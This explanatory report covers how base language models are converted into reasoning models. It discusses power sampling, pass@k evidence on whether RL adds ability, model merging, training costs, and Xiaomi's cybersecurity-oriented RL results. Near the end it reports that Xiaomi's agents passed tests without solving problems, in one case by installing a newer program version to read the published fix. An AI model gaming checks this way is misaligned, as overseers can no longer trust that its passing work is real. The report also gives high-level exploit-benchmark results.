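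Power sampling raised the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 from 49.6% to 74.8%, close to the 78.5% that GRPO achieved. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, power sampling scored 57.3%, compared with 53.7% for GRPO.

The comparison is less impressive than it looks. Lowering the temperature alone reached 69.0% on MATH-500, so about three quarters of the gain came from a setting that anyone can change. The GRPO models were trained only on mathematics, so they are a weak baseline for programming. The answers were also short, averaging 679 tokens. The method generates about N · T / (4B) times as many tokens as ordinary sampling, where N is the number of attempts per block, T is the length of the answer and B is the block size. That is 8.84 times as many for these answers, and it would be about 260 times as many for a 20,000-token chain of thought with the same settings.

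Later work has reduced the computation required. *Power-SMC* (2026) reports similar accuracy at 7 to 40 times the speed. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) avoids the repeated rewriting and matches or beats the original method's scores. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) concentrates the rewriting on places where the model's next-token predictions are uncertain, because rewriting elsewhere mostly produces the same text.

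Harder problems limit power sampling more seriously than the computation it requires. If a base model gives a common mistake twice the probability of the correct solution, raising both probabilities to the fourth power makes the mistake 16 times as likely as the solution. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared power sampling with reinforcement learning on the same base models. For Qwen3-4B-Base on MATH-500, power sampling raised the score from 71.1% to 73.5%, while reinforcement learning reached 84.4%. On AIME problems, power sampling gave no consistent improvement, and the larger Qwen3-8B-Base did worse with it than with ordinary sampling. The share of AIME answers that hit the length limit or otherwise ended without a result rose from 12.2% to 22.4%.

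Zhang and colleagues also found that forcing the base model to begin its answers with "Alright", as their reinforcement-trained model did, raised its score on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 13.2%, about 35% of the way to the trained model's 19.3%. Most of the remaining gain came from later token choices. When they let the base model write but used the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' choices differed, about 4% of the time, they recovered 90.5% of the gain. The visible difference between the models is therefore small, but the trained model is needed to identify the important 4%. Fixed rules for inserting words such as "Wait" did not work as a substitute.

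A simpler option for someone who can check answers is to sample many and keep one that passes. The base model solved 30% of those AIME problems at least once in 16 tries, more than the trained model solved in one. Its answers were half as long, so the 16 tries took roughly eight times as much text. The method suits tasks like programming, where the user can run the result, but is much less useful when a wrong answer looks right. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* that when the check is incomplete, taking more samples also gives more wrong answers a chance to pass.

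Sampling tricks show that base models can do more than a casual test would suggest, so evaluators have good reason to use these tricks. But they do not yet make a base model equivalent to R1.

### How developers combine the methods in 2026

Leading open developers now train several specialist models and merge them. For V4, DeepSeek trained a separate specialist for each subject area, such as mathematics or programming, first on supervised examples and then with GRPO. It also trained specialists to reason at different lengths, which gave V4 its reasoning modes.

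It then merged more than ten of these teachers into one model through on-policy distillation. The student model writes its own answers, and at each position the relevant teacher supplies a probability for every possible next token. Training reduces a weighted sum of the differences between student and teachers:

L(θ) = Σᵢ wᵢ · D_KL(π_θ ‖ π_Eᵢ)

where π_θ is the student, π_Eᵢ is teacher i and wᵢ is that teacher's weight. In s1's method a model copies text that the teacher wrote. Here the student gets corrections on its own text, including its own mistakes, and it gets them at every token where GRPO gives one reward for a whole answer. An outsider can do this only with a teacher whose full probabilities they can see, which in practice means one with open weights.

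DeepSeek has also extended reinforcement learning to tasks whose answers can't be checked simply. For V4, it wrote scoring guides and had the model grade answers against them, while also training the model to be a better grader. R1's developers had avoided this kind of grader for reasoning problems because of reward hacking. DeepSeek says the new approach scores answers robustly and needs few human annotations.

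*K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a similar process at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi. The name is unrelated to Moonshot AI's Kimi K2. The team used its largest model to train five specialist models: one each for search, office work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and following instructions while admitting when it doesn't know something. The team then combined the specialists' weights directly, which took a few minutes, and used supervised training to fix the remaining weaknesses.

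Some of the conversion happened even earlier, because from the start of mid-training the team added reasoning data and records of agents doing tasks.

### How much of the recipe is public

When R1 came out, the main gap in the published material was the practice problems and their checks. The current version of *DeepSeek-R1* partly fills it by giving the number and type of problems, the main training settings, and the method for making tests for programming problems, in which an older DeepSeek model wrote programs to generate the tests. But the paper only describes its 26,000 mathematics problems, so anyone repeating the run must assemble their own collection. DeepSeek names hard questions and a reliable checker, along with enough computing power, as the key to the approach.

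Muennighoff and colleagues released the data, code and model from their small-scale conversion, so anyone with the hardware can repeat the training in an afternoon.

This changed for large models in November 2026, when the university released K2-Horizon along with its reinforcement-learning software, checkpoints from every stage of training, and the pipelines that generate its mid-training and post-training data. Its developers say that open releases disclose such data pipelines less often than any other part, which suggests that most leading developers still keep theirs private. In a comparison with four recent open-weight models, including GLM-5.2, the largest K2-Horizon model came first or second on most agent and coding tests but was weaker on expert-level science.

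Even a complete recipe takes work to apply. The K2-Horizon team had to change its own for different model sizes. When it gave its 0.9-billion-parameter model the usual mathematics training, the model's answers lost their variety and learning stalled, so the team alternated between mathematics and programming. The small models also tended to get stuck repeating themselves after training on long tasks, and needed an extra stage to fix this. Someone who applies the published code to another company's base model should expect similar problems and will have to recognise and fix them.

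## Whether reasoning training adds ability or brings out what the base model had

R1-Zero's large gain on the AIME may mean that training taught the model to solve problems it could not solve before. Or training may only have made the model reliable on problems it already solved occasionally, which researchers call sharpening. The argument about base models is strongest if reasoning training only sharpens. An average score can't show which effect occurred, since either would raise it.

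### Counting many tries

Researchers try to separate the two effects by giving the base model many attempts at each problem. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model gets a problem right 2% of the time. The chance that it fails 256 times in a row is 0.98²⁵⁶, or about 0.6%, so its pass@1 is 2% and its pass@256 is about 99.4%. If reasoning training then raises pass@1 to 80%, pass@256 barely changes, which is the pattern expected from sharpening. If the base model could never solve the problem and training raises pass@1 only from 0 to 2%, pass@256 rises from 0 to about 99.4%.

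Nobody knows p exactly, so testers draw n answers, where n is at least k, count the c correct ones, and calculate

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct answer. With ten answers, two of them correct, the estimate of pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 78%. The testers then average over all the problems.

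A high pass@k helps only someone who can recognise the right answer. In the 2% example, 256 tries produce about five correct answers and 251 wrong ones. Someone with no automatic check has to choose among them, and choosing the most common answer fails if the same wrong answer appears in, say, 10% of the tries. Reinforcement learning removes this difficulty for the user because the trainer checks answers in advance.

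### The evidence for sharpening

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, applied the test to many public models. For mathematics, they compared each of four base models (Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B) with a version that other researchers had trained with GRPO. The six benchmarks ranged from school word problems to the AIME. They also tested programming and problems with images, where the starting models were already instruction-tuned.

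The trained models scored higher when each model had one try per problem. As the number of tries rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and then overtook them. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine points with 128 tries.

Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves with GRPO on competition problems from the Omni-MATH collection, and measured the model as training went on.

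| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

After training, the model was almost three times as likely to solve a new problem on the first try, but the share of problems it could solve within 256 tries fell by about five percentage points. Training had made the model more likely to produce the solutions it already found most often and less likely to produce some rarer ones. On the 2024 AIME, one 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved.

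Some of these successes could be lucky guesses, since every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999 and a model with hundreds of tries will sometimes guess correctly. Yue and colleagues removed the problems that the model could guess without working them out, then read its solutions to the hardest remaining ones. Leaving out one ambiguous case, they found at least one sound solution for five of six problems. They also found the same pattern in programming, where it is very hard to pass every test by chance.

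One base-model solution that the paper prints as correct contains two arithmetic errors that cancel out. The problem asks how many residents of a town own all four of certain items. The model gets a negative number of people, notices that this is impossible, and starts over. After another failed attempt, it sets up the right equation. It then adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024, and it calculates 437 plus twice 234 as 805 instead of 905. Because both results are too low by 100, the model still reaches the correct answer, 73. The example shows a model with no reasoning training noticing a mistake and trying again, which many people attribute to such training. It also shows that "solved at least once" can be a generous standard, because it can include correct answers reached through faulty work.

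*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 school word problems that a small Qwen model got right after reinforcement learning but wrong before it, when giving its most likely answer. With up to 64 tries at each problem, the model solved all 29 even without that training. Longer training modestly improved reasoning, but learning to format answers properly had a much larger effect.

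These results apply more to small training runs than to large ones. The run in the table used 128 problems per step and eight answers to each problem. That makes about 460,000 answers in total, less than a tenth as many as in R1-Zero's run. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much more training would eventually take a model beyond what its base model can do.

### The evidence for new ability

In ProRL (2025), NVIDIA researchers tried to take a 1.5-billion-parameter model beyond its base model's abilities by running reinforcement learning for much longer than usual, with measures to keep its answers varied. They concluded that this expanded what the model could solve.

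In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), including four of ProRL's eight authors, tested that conclusion with far more tries, up to 16,384 per question on some puzzles. Across 3,404 questions, the later of two ProRL models solved 48 that the starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model had solved. Only nine of the 48 were in mathematics. Training raised first-try accuracy on a hard graph-colouring puzzle from 12% to 96%, but the starting model also solved every puzzle when given 2,048 tries. On a few other kinds of puzzle, the trained model kept its lead even at the largest number of tries.

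So ProRL training added some ability but removed more. It is also an imperfect test of whether reasoning training adds ability to a base model, because DeepSeek had already trained the starting model on R1's reasoning traces.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) report much larger gains in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. With GRPO, a model learns nothing from a problem when every sampled answer is wrong, so they sampled 256 answers to each training problem to find the problems at or just beyond the model's limit. They trained the model on solutions that a stronger model wrote for a few of these, then ran GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty. They repeated the cycle three times.

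Pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points across five models and three mathematics tests, while ordinary GRPO lowered it by 0.5. Of the 538 problems in total that the starting models had failed, 226 became solvable. About 38 problems that the starting models had solved were no longer solved after training, a much better ratio of gains to losses than ProRL's.

Two things weaken this result as evidence that reinforcement learning creates ability. The stronger model wrote 20 to 43 solutions per cycle, or 60 to 103 in total for each model, so some of what was new came from a teacher. The starting scores are also suspiciously low. An 8-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's traces solved only 16.7% of the 2024 AIME in 256 tries, while a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model tested by Wu and colleagues solved 83.3% in the same number of tries. Cai and colleagues' settings probably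 held the models back, perhaps by cutting off long answers, and part of the gain could come from models learning to work within those settings.

Tasks that require a model to use tools might leave more room for new ability. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions with a search tool. Some questions needed two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. Repeating a single search many times can't replace the second search, so they varied the number of attempts and the number of searches allowed in each. With 64 attempts and up to five rounds of searching, the starting model solved 77 of 100 such questions and the trained model solved 81, gaining five and losing one. On mathematics, which the training left out, both solved 84. The gain in search is in the direction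 Zhai and colleagues expected, but it is small enough to be chance.

### What separates the results

*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) describes an experiment in which reasoning training sometimes added ability and sometimes brought out what the base model already had. The researchers trained small models from scratch on invented arithmetic problems, so they knew exactly what each model had seen. Pretraining covered problems with two to ten operations. They counted a solution as correct only if every step was right, which rules out lucky guesses.

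Reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128 on problems like those seen in pretraining. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the model could solve only occasionally, raised pass@128 on those problems and on harder ones with 15 to 20. The largest gain was 42 points. Training on problems that were far too hard did not help, for the reason Cai and colleagues give.

Differences in the problems used for training and testing explain much of the disagreement. Yue and colleagues tested mostly on school and competition mathematics, which is common in Qwen models' training data, and they chose training problems without regard to the limit of what the model could solve. Cai and colleagues looked for problems at that limit and trained on them. ProRL's gains came mostly from puzzles outside mathematics, where the starting model had more room to improve.

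Reinforcement learning still needs the base model to have some relevant knowledge. When Zhang, Neubig and Yue put familiar arithmetic into an unfamiliar setting, reinforcement learning failed if none or only 0.1% of the pretraining data came from that setting. With 1%, it succeeded even on the hardest problems. In *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Agashe, Srinivasa and colleagues saw something similar with Q, an obscure programming language used in finance. Their starting model had trained on Q code but solved none of the test problems. Ordinary GRPO raised the share of valid Q programs from 3.1% to 89.1%, but only 5% of the programs passed all their tests. When the researchers also showed the model worked examples during training and gradually withdrew them, 26.3% passed.

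Much of what reinforcement learning adds seems to be skill in combining abilities the model already has. Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning*, found that breaking a problem into smaller questions raised pass@k without further training, which suggests that the model could already solve the parts but failed to combine them. Training can improve this skill. In *Composition-RL* (2026), a model with 4 billion parameters scored 40.3% on problems made of three linked parts after ordinary reinforcement learning, and 69.4% when its training included two-part problems. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained models on a game that involves combining given numbers to reach a target. The models then handled more numbers than they had trained with, and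 produced solutions with structures that were absent from training.

Researchers disagree about whether a model can learn to combine skills through reinforcement learning alone. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model that had first seen worked examples of two-part problems learned through training to solve problems with three to five parts. Without those examples it made no progress, even though it could do each part separately. In an earlier experiment, however, no such examples were necessary. There is less evidence that models learn wholly new strategies. In *OMEGA* (2025), which tests this directly in mathematics, accuracy stayed near zero in most cases after training.

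The distinction also depends on how many tries count as "many". As Wu and colleagues point out, a language model gives every possible text some probability, so no solution is strictly impossible for it. Even after 256 failures in a row, we can conclude only that its success rate is probably below 1.2%. A solution that would take a million tries to find is of no practical use, so training that makes the model produce it often has added ability as far as risk is concerned.

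On long tasks especially, making a model more reliable at steps it can already do can amount to a new ability. Suppose a task has 50 steps that must all go right, and nobody can tell whether a step worked until the end. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes about one attempt in 70,000, so its chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) is 0.4%. If training raises its reliability on each step to 98%, it completes 36% of attempts. This would look like a new ability in a test of the whole task, although a test of single steps would show only sharpening. The numbers are only illustrative, because real steps are not independent and a model can often correct an earlier mistake. Still, the example is a reason to be careful about applying results from short mathematics problems to agents that work for hours.

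### Why some base models convert better than others

In early 2025, researchers noticed that reinforcement learning worked much better on Qwen base models than on Llama ones. Gandhi and colleagues (2025) gave two small models, one from each family, the same training on a number game like the one above. Qwen improved far more, and Llama stalled. They traced the difference to four habits: checking one's work, abandoning a failed approach, setting intermediate goals, and working backwards from the target. Qwen did these things before training, while Llama rarely did. After Llama had trained on examples of these habits, reinforcement learning improved it about as much as Qwen, even when the answers in the examples were wrong.

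This fits the way GRPO works, since it can make a useful habit more common only if the model already shows the habit sometimes.

Cai and colleagues found a similar gap on larger models. Ordinary GRPO raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's first-try score on MATH-500 from 49.8% to 66.4% and left its pass@256 almost unchanged. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's first-try score rose only from 9.2% to 12.4%, and its pass@256 fell from 73.6% to 55.4%. With the curriculum and the teacher's solutions, Llama's pass@256 rose to 88.0%.

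Qwen is a better starting point than Llama for some tasks and a worse one for others. Agashe and colleagues trained small models from both families on several puzzles. Ordinary GRPO took Qwen from 4% to 48% and Llama from 3% to 21% on a puzzle where the player combines four numbers to make 24. But Llama reached 96% on spelling words backwards, compared with 51% for Qwen, and 80% on sorting words, compared with 53% for Qwen. How much a base model improves with training depends on what it learned in pretraining as well as on the task.

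Most of the evidence for sharpening comes from Qwen models, which are popular with researchers, and from mathematics, a combination in which the base model is unusually well prepared. Some experiments found that training with even noisy or meaningless rewards improved results, which is easier to explain if training brings out existing habits than if it teaches new ones. These findings may not carry over to less prepared base models. In tests by Wu and colleagues, problems that the starting model had never solved made up 10% of the successes of a trained OLMo model with 1 billion parameters, but at most 2% for the six larger models. Even so, training left the OLMo model able to solve fewer problems overall than before.

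### Base models that have already seen reasoning

Mid-training is a common explanation for the gap between Qwen and Llama. Zhang, Neubig and Yue cite work in which Llama models mid-trained on structured reasoning data responded to reinforcement learning about as well as stronger Qwen models. In their own experiments, splitting a fixed amount of computing between mid-training and reinforcement learning beat spending it all on reinforcement learning by 10.8% on the hardest problems. For problems only slightly beyond pretraining, the best first-try results came from spending most of the computing on mid-training and a little on reinforcement learning, while much harder problems needed more reinforcement learning.

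Many recent base models have already trained on reasoning data, so comparing one with its reasoning version can mislead. Such a base model will solve more problems in 256 tries than it would have without that data, which makes the later reinforcement learning look more like sharpening. That description could be accurate for the reinforcement learning even if the earlier training on reasoning data had added a great deal of ability.

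The models in these experiments are also small by current standards. The largest has 32 billion parameters, about a fiftieth the size of DeepSeek's V4-Pro, and most date from 2024. Nobody has published a comparable test of a 2026 flagship and its base, so how much the final stage adds at that scale is still unknown.

People deciding whether to release a model learn little from being told it is "only a base model" unless they also know what went into its mid-training.

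### What each answer means for a release

If reasoning training only brings out ability the base model already had, the first premise of the argument holds in its strong form. People still have to convert the base model into a reasoning model, or generate many answers and check them, to use that ability. Current training methods leave much of it unused. In the Omni-MATH run, the base model could solve 69.1% of new problems within 256 tries, while the trained model solved 28.3% on the first try. Better training could make a public base model considerably more useful without anyone releasing new weights.

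If the training adds ability, publishing the reasoning model's weights gives people something the base model lacks. The premise could still hold, because it also covers abilities that the base model can acquire through further training, and others may be able to reproduce what the developer added. Cai and colleagues used about 1,900 practice problems and at most 103 teacher-written solutions per model, which a small research group could easily assemble. Reproducing the long training runs behind a leading model is much harder.

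The answer also depends on how the base model is converted. Yue and colleagues compared a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's traces with its base model. The distilled model had the higher pass@k at every k they tried, and they took this to mean that it had learned new ways of reasoning from R1. Distillation, the cheapest way to convert a base model, is therefore also the one with the clearest evidence of adding ability, and that ability comes from another reasoning model.

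On balance, the idea that reasoning training brings out ability the base model already had is well supported for mathematics and programming problems that pretraining covers thoroughly. It is less well supported where pretraining data was thin, as with the programming language Q, because reinforcement learning had little to build on. For long tasks, a base model may have most of the necessary skills and still almost never succeed.

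A developer deciding whether to publish a base model can use pass@k as a warning. If the model solves a dangerous problem once in 256 tries, the developer should assume that somebody will train it to do so reliably. But a low pass@k on a long task offers little reassurance. The model in the 50-step example would almost certainly fail all 256 attempts, yet it would succeed a third of the time after training that only made each step more reliable. Testing the steps separately would reveal this risk before release.

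## What the conversion costs and who can carry it out

DeepSeek used about 5% as much computing to turn V3 into R1 as it had used to make V3. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the conversion took 147,000 hours on Nvidia's H800 chips, which would cost $294,000 at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. DeepSeek reported 2.788 million hours for V3, as quoted in *DeepResearchEval* (2026). At the same price, that comes to $5.576 million, the figure cited in *Olmo 3* (2025), Ai2's report on a family of open models. Zvi's guess of $2–3 million for the conversion was therefore seven to ten times too high, at least for the final training runs.

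Training R1-Zero took 198 hours on 512 chips and accounted for more than two thirds of the cost. Training R1 itself took about 80 hours on the same chips and cost $82,000, and generating the examples for its supervised training cost another $10,000. R1-Zero's direct contribution to R1 was the cold-start traces, so anyone who can get suitable traces elsewhere can skip that run and avoid most of the cost.

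### Other published costs

In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) measured the computing used at each stage of building Olmo 3. The 32-billion-parameter base model took 1.12 million H100 GPU-hours. The last two stages of its reasoning version, training on pairs of better and worse replies and then reinforcement learning, took 97,000 hours, about 9% as much. That figure understates the computing needed for the conversion because their total for the base includes supervised training on reasoning traces. Pretraining alone took about 1.05 million hours, so everything after it, including mid-training, took roughly 170,000 hours and would cost about $340,000.

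The instruction-tuned version of the same model needed only 7,000 hours after the shared stages. The reasoning version needed so many more hours mainly because its attempts during reinforcement learning averaged over 10,000 tokens. Generating these attempts used 87% of the energy in the last two stages. The chips that updated the weights were idle about three quarters of the time, waiting for attempts to finish.

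Reinforcement learning costs far less for small models than for large ones. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports runs on models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, which took between 9 and 38 hours on one server with eight H100s. Some of those models could already reason, so the figures reflect what a training run takes more than what a whole conversion takes. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning took five times as many chip-hours as all other training combined for its two models, which have 8 and 30 billion parameters. By contrast, the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for its largest model, according to *MiMo-V2.6* (2026).

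| Training | Starting point | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| V3, for comparison | Nothing | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro, reinforcement learning | Model already trained on agent records | Not published | $2,600,000 (Xiaomi's figure) |
| R1, including R1-Zero | V3's base model | 147,000 | $294,000 |
| Olmo 3 32B Think, last two stages | Model already trained on reasoning traces | 97,000 | $193,000 |
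| *CantoneseLLM v2*, reinforcement learning on both models | Models already fine-tuned | 1,697 | $3,400 |
| 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, reinforcement learning | Existing Qwen model | 307 | $610 |
| s1 | Instruction-tuned model | 7 | $14 |

(The six dollars usually quoted for s1 implies a rental price below $1 an hour.)

The costs differ by a factor of almost 200,000, so any claim that the conversion is cheap needs to specify which conversion it means. Only the R1 row covers the full conversion from a plain base model to a general-purpose reasoning model. In the other rows, somebody had already paid for part of the work.

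A modest setup can produce a strong reasoning model when the starting model is good. In *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling*, Li, Zhan and colleagues (2026), from Shanghai AI Laboratory and several universities, built SU-01 from a 30-billion-parameter model that could already reason. They trained it on 338,000 traces from a DeepSeek model using eight chips, then ran 200 steps of reinforcement learning on 64 chips. During the second half of the reinforcement learning, another 32 chips ran a DeepSeek model that graded proofs. They did not publish chip-hours or a price.

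Supervised training first lowered the model's score for correct answers on one set of olympiad problems from 69.2% to 59.8%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 77.2%. On a test that grades whole proofs, the score rose from 20.0% to 57.6% over the full training. Li and colleagues started from a finished reasoning model because they found this more efficient than teaching the same behaviour to a base model. SU-01 is therefore good evidence that a small group can improve an open reasoning model, though it is only weak evidence of what it costs to make one from a base model.

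### Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6

Xiaomi's October 2026 report is the most detailed account so far of what it costs to train a very large model as an agent. MiMo-V2.6-Pro has 1.02 trillion parameters and uses 42 billion of them for each token. A smaller version, Flash, has 310 billion parameters. Xiaomi gave both models mid-training on records of agents at work and a short round of supervised training. It then spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for Pro and $0.9 million for Flash.

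Each step used 1,568 tasks with 16 attempts at each, or about 25,000 attempts. The attempts were long, at roughly 110,000 to 150,000 tokens, because an agent that repairs software has to read files, run programs and react to the results. If the 30 steps in Xiaomi's published timeline are the whole run, each attempt by Pro cost about $3.50. Each attempt by R1-Zero, which mostly solved self-contained problems, cost about four cents.

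Over the run, Pro's score on DeepSWE, a test of long software-engineering tasks, rose from 58.4 to 72.6, and Flash's rose from 48.7 to 65.7. After a final distillation stage, Pro scored 71.9, compared with 74.0 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 73.0 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

The $2.6 million paid for only part of that ability. Xiaomi's previous model, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, scored 19.0 on the same test, so most of the improvement between generations came before reinforcement learning. Xiaomi didn't publish the cost of mid-training or the supervised stage, and someone starting from a plain base model would have to pay for both.

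About 4% of the reinforcement learning tasks were in cybersecurity. The agent received a program's source code, a runnable copy and a description of one known bug, and had to produce an input that triggered the bug. An automatic check compared the type and location of the resulting crash with the original bug report. Xiaomi describes this skill as a foundation for developing exploits, attacks that use a bug to gain some control over a system.

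| Cybersecurity test | MiMo-V2.5-Pro | MiMo-V2.6-Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CyberGym (triggering known bugs) | 40.0 | 94.0 | Not reported |
| SEC Bench Pro (triggering complex bugs) | 17.7 | 66.3 | 79.1 |
| ExploitBench (progress through the stages of an attack) | 16.6 | 47.9 | 78.5 |
| ExploitGym (developing working exploits) | 0.2 | 17.8 | 30.3 |

Pro's best score was on the test most like its training tasks, but it trailed GPT-5.6 Sol by a wide margin on the two exploit tests. The table compares two generations of model, so it can't show how much reinforcement learning contributed. Xiaomi also corrected CyberGym test environments that it considered faulty, which makes those scores hard to compare with other companies' results.

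In a smaller experiment, Xiaomi measured the gain from each training stage using Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B, a model small enough to run on a single chip. Xiaomi first trained it on text generated by MiMo, then applied reinforcement learning on bug-triggering tasks. The model's score on Xiaomi's own cybersecurity test rose from 5.7 to 31.3 after the supervised training and to 47.0 after reinforcement learning. The test tasks resemble the training tasks, so the gain may not extend to other kinds of hacking.

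Xiaomi published the 9-billion-parameter model as it stood after supervised training, along with its reinforcement learning software and about 7,000 practice tasks with their checks. About 3,000 of the tasks are in software engineering, 2,000 in web design, 1,000 in office-style knowledge work and 1,000 in triggering known bugs. An outsider can now download a small agent model and tasks to train it on instead of building them.

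### What the published figures leave out

Most of these figures cover only the runs that worked. The Cantonese team also counted its failed attempts, which took 775 chip-hours and raised the compute used for reinforcement learning by 46%. DeepSeek's $294,000 leaves out earlier experiments on a 30-billion-parameter model, which the company used to decide whether the full run was worth trying.

Experiments can cost far more than the final run. Morrison and colleagues found that development, meaning trial runs, failures and comparisons of settings, used 82% of the 8.34 million chip-hours behind Olmo 3 and 91–93% of those spent on reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning for all the Olmo 3 models took a total of about 1.4 million chip-hours, or $2.8 million at $2 an hour, although the final run for the largest reasoning model cost less than $200,000. That total doesn't include the 4.9 million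 hours Ai2 used on a government supercomputer's less powerful AMD chips to generate training data.

If final runs made up the same 7–9% of DeepSeek's spending, the whole R1 project would have cost between $3.3 million and $4.2 million in computing. Zvi's estimate of $2–3 million would then be a little low. DeepSeek's actual share is unknown, but an estimate that is far too high for the final run can still be reasonable for the whole project.

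The same pattern holds for whole companies. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated that final runs accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. The figures were 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two Chinese companies that had disclosed their spending before going public. These runs include pretraining, so the figures are only a rough guide to the conversion.

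Someone who copies a known method can avoid much of this expense. Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share of their budget on final runs, because they can learn from leaders which ideas work. MiniMax fits that expectation but Z.ai doesn't, so the evidence is inconclusive. The argument is probably stronger for converting a base model with a published recipe than for building a competitive company. However, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on post-training, notes that one team ran on the order of thousands of experiments and evaluations on small models to develop its recipe, and a new base model needs at least some of that tuning again. For Olmo 3's supervised stage, Ai2 ran training at four learning rates in parallel, each on 256 chips for 36 hours.

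Practice tasks also take a lot of work to make. Xiaomi's agents often found ways to pass a test without solving the problem. One agent, asked to fix a bug in an old version of a program, installed a newer version and read the published fix. Xiaomi removed such leaks and had another agent look for more, repeating this until that agent found none. A converter who skips this work risks paying to train a model that passes tests without solving the problems.

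The figures also leave out staff costs. Ten engineers at $200,000 a year (an invented but modest salary) would cost $1 million over six months, more than three times R1's published cost. Xiaomi's list of failures shows some of the work such engineers do. Memory errors and network faults interrupted both of its runs. In an early version of Pro's training, the share of the model's specialised sub-networks receiving almost no tokens rose from 0.5% to 22% within 20 steps. Xiaomi's engineers traced the problem to the router, the part of the model that assigns tokens to these sub-networks, and stopped training that part. Less experienced engineers might have abandoned the run or missed the problem.

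Just fitting a very large model in memory for training takes a lot of hardware. The usual training method needs about 16 bytes per parameter, because the chips must hold the weights, the proposed changes to them and running averages of earlier changes. A 32-billion-parameter model needs about 512 gigabytes, which fits on one server with eight 80-gigabyte chips. A model with 1.02 trillion parameters needs about 16,300 gigabytes, or more than 200 such chips. Engineers can reduce the number of chips needed by moving some of the data to ordinary memory or by training only a small set of added weights. Xiaomi moved some of the data to ordinary memory and still used thousands of chips in a single run.

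### How far developers have scaled reinforcement learning

The 5% figure for R1 dates from January 2025, and developers have probably moved towards more reinforcement learning since then. A rough calculation for MiMo-V2.6-Pro supports this. Pretraining takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, so 42 billion active parameters and 30 trillion tokens require

6 × (42 × 10⁹) × (30 × 10¹²) ≈ 7.6 × 10²⁴ operations

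Denain and Wu assume that chips of this type achieve 15–35% of their maximum speed in pretraining. At $2 an hour per chip, Pro's pretraining would have cost $12 million to $28 million, and the $2.6 million for reinforcement learning would be 9–21% of that.

The figures of 5% for R1, 9% for Olmo 3 and 9–21% for MiMo-V2.6-Pro come from three developers using different methods, so they don't establish a trend. Even less information is available about the strongest closed models. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) describes reinforcement learning as a small fraction of total training cost when OpenAI was developing o1 and o3, but gives no comparable figure for later models. If the share rises, outsiders will need more money to match the official reasoning version, and publishing that version will add more to what people could have made cheaply themselves.

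Long tasks are one reason to expect higher costs. The Oxford researcher Toby Ord explained the problem in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). In pretraining, a model learns something from every token, about 3 bits by Ord's estimate. In reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail check, it learns only whether the whole attempt succeeded. If the chance of success is p, the result carries

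H(p) = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. This is at most 1 bit, when p is 50%, and falls to 0.08 bits when p is 1%. With attempts of 10,000 tokens, the model gets at most 0.0001 bits per token, about 30,000 times less than in pretraining. With attempts of a million tokens, the difference is in the millions.

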